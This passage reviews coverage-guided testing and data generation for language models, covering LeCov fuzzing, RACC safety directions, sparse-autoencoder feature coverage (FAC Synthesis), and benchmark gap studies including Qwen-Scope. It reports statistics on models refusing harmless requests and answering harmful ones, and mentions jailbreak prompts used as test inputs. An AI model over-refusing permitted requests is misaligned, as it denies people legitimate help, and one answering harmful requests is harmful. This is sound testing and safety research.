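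*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines nine criteria for testing language models, with separate targets for attention, neurons and uncertainty. The attention criteria summarise each head's output values by their mean, variance and two measures of shape, and divide the range of each summary into sections. The neuron criteria count neurons that pass a threshold once, pass it repeatedly, or rank among the most active in their layer while the model generates its answer. The uncertainty criteria divide the range of the model's confidence into sections. All the criteria check every generated token, so a strong response to a single token can cover a target, but longer answers also have more chances to cover targets, regardless of their content.

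Xie and colleagues used these criteria to guide a fuzzer on three models from the Llama 2 generation, looking for untruthful or toxic answers. One baseline added altered prompts to the pool at random, which is close to the control missing from Ren and colleagues' experiment. Xie and colleagues report that their criteria led to a higher share of failing tests than the methods they compared them with. The weak point is the validity of the tests, because the alterations included deleting, inserting and swapping words at random. If this changes a question's meaning, a judge that still checks against the original answer may count a reasonable response as untruthful.

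More recent work measures directions linked to harmful requests instead of individual neurons. For Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, the reason is that most neuron activity has nothing to do with safety. They feed 100 harmful prompts of different kinds to a model, record the activations in its middle layers, and use principal component analysis to find the 64 directions along which these activations vary most. The score of a new prompt x on direction v_j is:

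f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the list of activations for the prompt and μ is their average over the 100 harmful prompts. The targets resemble those of the older criteria. A direction is covered if a prompt scores above a threshold on it, and further criteria divide the scores into sections, count pairs of directions that are high together, or group similar prompts into clusters.

Wei and colleagues tested these criteria on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They began with a set of harmful requests and added equal numbers of other prompts. The table gives the average relative increase in coverage on one of their two benchmarks.

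| Added prompts | Five neuron criteria | Six safety criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Other harmful requests | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Paraphrases | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| Harmless requests | 21.6% | 0.8% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 9.6% | 7.7% |

Coverage under the neuron criteria rose most for harmless requests, so a generator guided by these criteria could raise coverage quickly by moving away from the harmful prompts it is supposed to test. This rise is still correct for a measure of general coverage, since a set of only harmful requests leaves a model's ordinary behaviour untested. The safety criteria respond little to harmless requests and paraphrases, so they suit this search better. They are less good at identifying the prompts that cause unsafe answers. Successful jailbreaks added only 1.9 percentage points more coverage than other harmful requests, and slightly less on the simplest of the six criteria.

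The simplest criterion also has a technical flaw, because it counts only high positive scores even though the sign of a principal direction is arbitrary. A reversed direction would describe the 100 harmful prompts equally well, but reversing it could change whether it counts as covered. More fundamentally, the directions come entirely from those prompts. If a model has a dangerous behaviour unlike anything in them, there may be no target for it, and a test set could reach full coverage without triggering it.

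## Language-model features missing from a dataset as targets for new inputs

The 64 directions that Wei and colleagues extracted from harmful prompts are unlabeled, so a tester who learns that no prompt has reached direction 37 still has to work out what kind of prompt would. A sparse autoencoder also finds directions in a model's activations, but people can describe many of them in words, such as "requests for help with a burglary". A language model can then write text that fits the description.

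### From activations to described features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many. If x is the list of activations in one layer on one token, it calculates:

features: z = ReLU(x · W)

reconstruction: x̂ = z · Wᵀ

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and the feature's value measures how strongly the activations point that way. Training adjusts W to keep the reconstruction close to the original while few features are active at once. One common version keeps the K features with the highest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B that has 4,096 activations, and kept 20 features per token.

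Features are useful because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and texts about recipes, football and law produce the activations below. The sparse autoencoder has three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and keeps only the feature with the highest activation.

| Text about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recipe feature | Football feature | Law feature | Kept |
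|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recipes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | recipe |
| football | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | football |
| law | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | law |

In every row, the kept feature reconstructs both activations exactly. Neuron 1 is active on both recipes and law, while each feature has only one topic. A dataset of recipe and football texts would have 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5, but it would activate only two of the three features, missing the one for law.

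Li and colleagues described a real feature by collecting the ten passages that activated it most strongly and having GPT-4o mini summarise what they shared. One feature responded to questions about whom to rob, another to requests for help with cheating in exams, and a third only to the word "According". The image fuzzer NSGen described individual neurons in a similar way. Descriptions matter more for text than for images because a generator cannot make tiny changes to text as it can to pixels.

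### Writing texts for the missing features

Li and colleagues call their method FAC Synthesis, after feature activation coverage. It starts with a small seed dataset and a larger reference corpus for the same task, and works as follows:

1. Run both through the model and the sparse autoencoder. A feature counts as active on a text if its highest activation on any token exceeds a threshold.
2. Keep only the features that GPT-4o mini judges relevant to the task from their descriptions.
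3. Subtract the features active in the seed data from those active in the reference corpus. The remainder are the missing features.
4. For each missing feature, have a language model write a few texts from the description. Pick one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly.
5. Show the model both texts as examples and have it write new candidates.
6. Keep the candidates that activate the feature most strongly, provided they pass the threshold.

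Using the highest activation avoids a problem of averaging over tokens, which can hide a strong response to one word. The coverage of a dataset is:

FAC = (relevant reference features active in the dataset) / (relevant reference features)

If the reference corpus activates five relevant features and a dataset activates three of them, the score is 3/5. The other two become targets. (The printed formula counts every relevant feature that the dataset activates, even one that is absent from the reference corpus, so taken literally it could exceed 100%.)

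The method can only identify a feature as missing if the reference corpus activates it. GPT-4o mini's relevance judgements seem fairly reliable. Two people checked samples of the features it had selected for three tasks, and both agreed that 84–86% were relevant.

Li and colleagues justify the method with an upper bound on how far a fine-tuned model's error on the real task can differ from its error on the generated training data:

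difference ≤ 2C · (distance between task data and generated data) + sampling error

Here C is the largest possible error on one text, and the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of texts. This distance is impractical to calculate, so a simpler measure based on which features occur replaces it. That measure is infinite while any reference feature is missing from the generated data, and becomes finite once the data cover them all. The argument gives a reason to fill gaps, but it doesn't show that the error will fall. The simpler measure counts a feature the same whether it occurs in one text or thousands, and a bound can shrink without the error changing.

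### Results after fine-tuning

The main experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B to recognise toxic queries. The reference corpus of 8,637 examples lacked 214 features, and the method produced 200 texts to target them. Li and colleagues compared these texts with sets of the same size from other generators. Magpie prompts a model to invent instructions without giving it examples, CoT-Self-Instruct has the model reason before it writes, Prismatic Synthesis targets regions of a training-gradient space that contain few examples, and SynAlign tries to match the distribution of real data.

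They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged queries that are toxic, and AUPRC averages precision as the classifier is adjusted to catch more of the toxic queries. About 7% of the 2,853 test queries were toxic, so random guessing would score about 7%.

| Training data | Fine-tuning inside the model | Training only the final classifier |
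|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no synthetic data | 38.97 | 38.97 |
| Full human-labeled dataset | 49.59 | 44.31 |
| Magpie | 44.18 | 37.97 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 50.86 | 43.68 |
| Prismatic Synthesis | 52.11 | 45.43 |
| SynAlign | 58.83 | 42.68 |
| FAC Synthesis | 62.60 | 49.12 |

The paper reports both 62.60 and 49.12 for the same model and method because the two columns use different training settings. The 62.60 comes from training with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers, so training can change how the model represents a query. The 49.12 comes from keeping the model fixed and training only the classifier on top of it. Most of the paper's follow-up experiments used the second setting.

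The lower figure is stronger evidence because its lead over the next best method is 3.7 points, with standard deviations below 1. With LoRA, the lead over SynAlign is 3.8 points, but the reported standard deviations are 4.4 and 3.8. The gains over the baseline are harder to interpret because the paper reports the same baseline, 38.97 ± 2.74, for both settings. If that baseline was measured in only one setting, the gain in the other reflects both the new data and a different training method.

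FAC Synthesis also had the highest average score on the other tasks. Accuracy at judging which of two answers people prefer rose from 62.9% to 76.2%, compared with 72.8% for Magpie. In the instruction-following task, a judge preferred the answers of a model trained on 2,000 generated examples to those of GPT-4 Turbo 21.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for SynAlign. The experiments on steering a model's behaviour are much weaker evidence, because they involved only five and seven missing features and the method kept three texts.

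### How much of the gain comes from coverage

Coverage and AUPRC had a correlation of 0.95 across the toxicity datasets and between 0.72 and 0.88 on the other tasks. Test-set size, which inflated many correlations in the image studies, is a smaller concern here because every method produced the same number of texts. But the datasets differed in other ways. A generator that writes mostly ordinary instructions will activate few toxicity features and also give the classifier few toxic examples to learn from, so coverage and AUPRC could both be low for the same reason.

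In a better experiment, Li and colleagues varied coverage directly by writing texts for 30%, 60%, 90% or 100% of the missing features. When they kept the total at 200 texts, AUPRC still rose with the share of features covered. At a fixed share of features, adding more texts helped only slightly. In one table, they report AUPRCs of 45.60, 46.62 and 49.12 for 30%, 60% and 100% of the features, but don't state there whether the number of texts was fixed.

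This rules out the size of the dataset as the explanation, but not its variety. With 30% of the features, the 200 texts had to cover about 64 descriptions, so each topic came up about three times. A dataset with more topics might be better training data regardless of how the topics were chosen. In a comparison that partly addresses this, texts written for randomly chosen features reached an AUPRC of 50.61 with LoRA, well below the 62.60 for missing features. However, many random features have nothing to do with toxicity, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a feature being relevant from the effect of it being missing. Separating them would require texts for relevant features that the seed data already covered.

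Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) made a comparison closer to this in *Qwen-Scope*. They generated safety training examples for Qwen3-8B from missing features, and in a control they replaced these examples with the same number of other synthetic safety examples. The feature-driven examples activated 99.74% of the target features.

| Safety training data | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
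|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 feature-driven | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Accuracy gives equal weight to harmful and harmless requests. It was almost six points higher with the feature-driven data than with the random synthetic data. Both sets were about safety, so this is good evidence that the choice of targets matters. But the whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests, and the model answered more harmful requests than it did with the random data. *Qwen-Scope* cautions that coverage alone does not guarantee better behaviour.

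### Training data and tests

All of these generated texts served as training data, so the results show whether a model improved but not whether the new inputs revealed faults in it. The same is true of the results from retraining image classifiers.

To find out whether missing features are a good place to look for faults, a tester could give the classifier the same 200 toxicity queries before it is trained on them and count its wrong answers. The tester would then do the same with 200 control queries, written in the same way for relevant features that the seed data already covered. If the classifier made more mistakes on the first set, missing features would be a good place to look. Li and colleagues do not report such a count.

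There is some reason to expect a positive result, because a classifier trained on the seed data has seen few or no examples with those features. But the underlying language model learned from far more text, and the sparse autoencoder has a feature only because the model already represents something similar. The model may well handle a topic that the seed data lack.

### Gaps in benchmarks

Two studies apply the same idea to benchmarks, the standard test sets for language models. The first appeared in December 2025. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, ran ten benchmarks through Llama 3.1 8B and measured how strongly each feature, which they call a concept, was active:

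benchmark coverage of c = (total activation of c) / (average total activation of all concepts)

Each concept's activation is averaged over the tokens of a question, so that longer questions don't count for more, and every benchmark gets equal weight. A value of 1 means average coverage. A concept counts as missing if its average over the ten benchmarks is practically zero.

They found 314 missing concepts, a little under 1% of the total. Several concerned the assistant itself, such as "The assistant needs to explain its limitations or capabilities", and others concerned legal regulation. All but one of the individual benchmarks lacked at least 30% of the concepts, although most concepts are irrelevant to any one benchmark. A language model then picked out missing concepts that seemed to belong in a given benchmark. For example, AGI Eval, a collection of exam questions, lacked "The need for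 thorough and objective assessment of evidence".

Some of these gaps may come from how activation is measured. The activation score covers only the input, not the model's answer. A concept such as an assistant explaining its limits would normally be active during the answer, so it could look missing even if a question reliably prompts that explanation. Other gaps match the benchmark's contents. Compilation and computer security were among the least covered concepts in SWE-Bench, which tests software repairs, and none of its twelve projects is a compiler or a security tool.

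Bohacek and colleagues also calculated how well the model does on each concept:

model score for c = (sum of score × activation of c over all questions) / (sum of activation of c over all questions)

Suppose a concept has activations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three questions, and the model gets only the second one wrong. The model's score for the concept is (0.6 + 0.1) / 1 = 0.7. This measure is closer to finding faults than coverage is, because it depends on whether the model's answers are correct. Low-scoring concepts included politely rejecting requests, adding numbers and checking palindromes.

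Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't show that the model is bad at the concept, since the concept may just occur in hard questions. One low-scoring concept was adjusting the contrast of images. The model processes only text, but the concept was active on image-editing scripts and tutorials. The scores were still stable when the researchers dropped a random fifth of the questions, with a standard deviation of 0.014 over 100 repetitions for the model scores.

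The study identifies the missing concepts as targets for new benchmark questions but leaves writing the questions to future work. It therefore does not test whether such questions would reveal more faults.

*Qwen-Scope* uses features for the opposite purpose, to find questions that a benchmark could do without. It records the features active on each question's last token and measures how quickly a growing random sample covers all the features in the benchmark. If c_n is the average share covered by n questions out of N, and F is the total number of features, then:

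redundancy = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N) / F

Four questions that all activate the same two features give (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 2 = 2. If each question instead activates two features that the others don't, the result is (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 1) / 8 ≈ 0.31.

To check this measure, the Qwen Team tested how well small samples of questions preserved the ranking of 26 versions of a model. Across 17 benchmarks, redundancy measured from features had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with redundancy measured from these rankings. A tester could therefore use features to estimate how many questions a ranking needs, without scoring any answers.

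The same features show which benchmarks overlap. MATH, a set of competition problems, activated 63% of the features activated by GSM8K, a set of school word problems, while GSM8K activated only 10% of those activated by MATH. *Qwen-Scope* concludes that a test suite containing MATH can safely drop GSM8K. That may be true for ranking models, but not necessarily for finding faults, because the other 37% of GSM8K's features would go untested. The shorter suite could rank two models the same way as before and still miss a fault in both.

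### When features do not activate reliably

The approach assumes that a feature activates whenever a text fits its description. A feature's sensitivity is how reliably it does this. If sensitivity is low, the seed data may contain several requests for help with a burglary without activating the burglary feature. The method would then report a gap that does not exist and generate inputs to fill it.

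The FAC experiments test this directly by generating texts from feature descriptions and checking whether the features activated. The language model had only the description in one version, and also had the strong and weak examples in the other. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages for the 214 missing toxicity features.

| Activation required | Features activated, description only | Features activated, with examples |
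|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 149 (69.6%) | 175 (81.8%) |
| above 1 | 88 (41.1%) | 98 (45.8%) |
| above 2 | 68 (31.8%) | 87 (40.7%) |

The examples helped at every threshold, but even with them, 39 features stayed inactive at the lowest threshold, and most stayed inactive at a threshold of 2. The descriptions may be inaccurate, the language model may have written poor texts, or the features may have low sensitivity. A text written from a feature's description is much less certain to activate that feature than a solver's answer is to activate a neuron. Missing features may also be harder to activate than others, since a feature that rarely responds to texts that fit its description is more likely to be absent from the seed data.

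Features can also activate on texts written for other features. In a robustness check, Li and colleagues replaced a fifth of the descriptions, about 43 of 214, with those of other features. About 35 of the affected features would normally have been covered, but coverage fell by only 24. Texts written for other features presumably activated the other 11 or so.

In a clearer case, *Qwen-Scope* looked for features behind a fault in which a model repeats itself endlessly, and found some that rose sharply as the repetition continued. The same features were active when a model repeated a question at the user's request. These features would therefore count as covered if a dataset contained a few such requests, even if no input triggered the fault.

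The list of missing features also depends on which sparse autoencoder is used. Bohacek and colleagues repeated their analysis with a sparse autoencoder trained on a different model and found similar themes but not the same concepts. For instance, one autoencoder had a concept for explaining how long something takes, where the other had a broader concept for dates and number sequences. A tester can use the list to find neglected areas, but should not treat each entry as a precise target.

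### Reasoning tasks

A feature mostly indicates what a text is about, so it is least useful when the difficulty lies in combining several steps. A feature for percentages could be active on both a one-step question and a ten-step problem, so it would count as covered even if the dataset contained only the one-step question. Li and colleagues acknowledge that features from a single layer may not be enough for reasoning that depends on many layers working together. They cite preliminary results on GSM8K and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, as a sign of this limit.

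The Qwen Team tried to produce better training answers by strengthening chosen features while a model wrote, but this was not enough to get correct answers on tasks that need precise multi-step reasoning. The team had more success deliberately causing endless repetition to use as a bad example in training. Features therefore seem better suited to finding neglected topics and recognisable habits than to finding errors inside a long argument. The evidence comes from models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters, much smaller than the leading systems of 2026.
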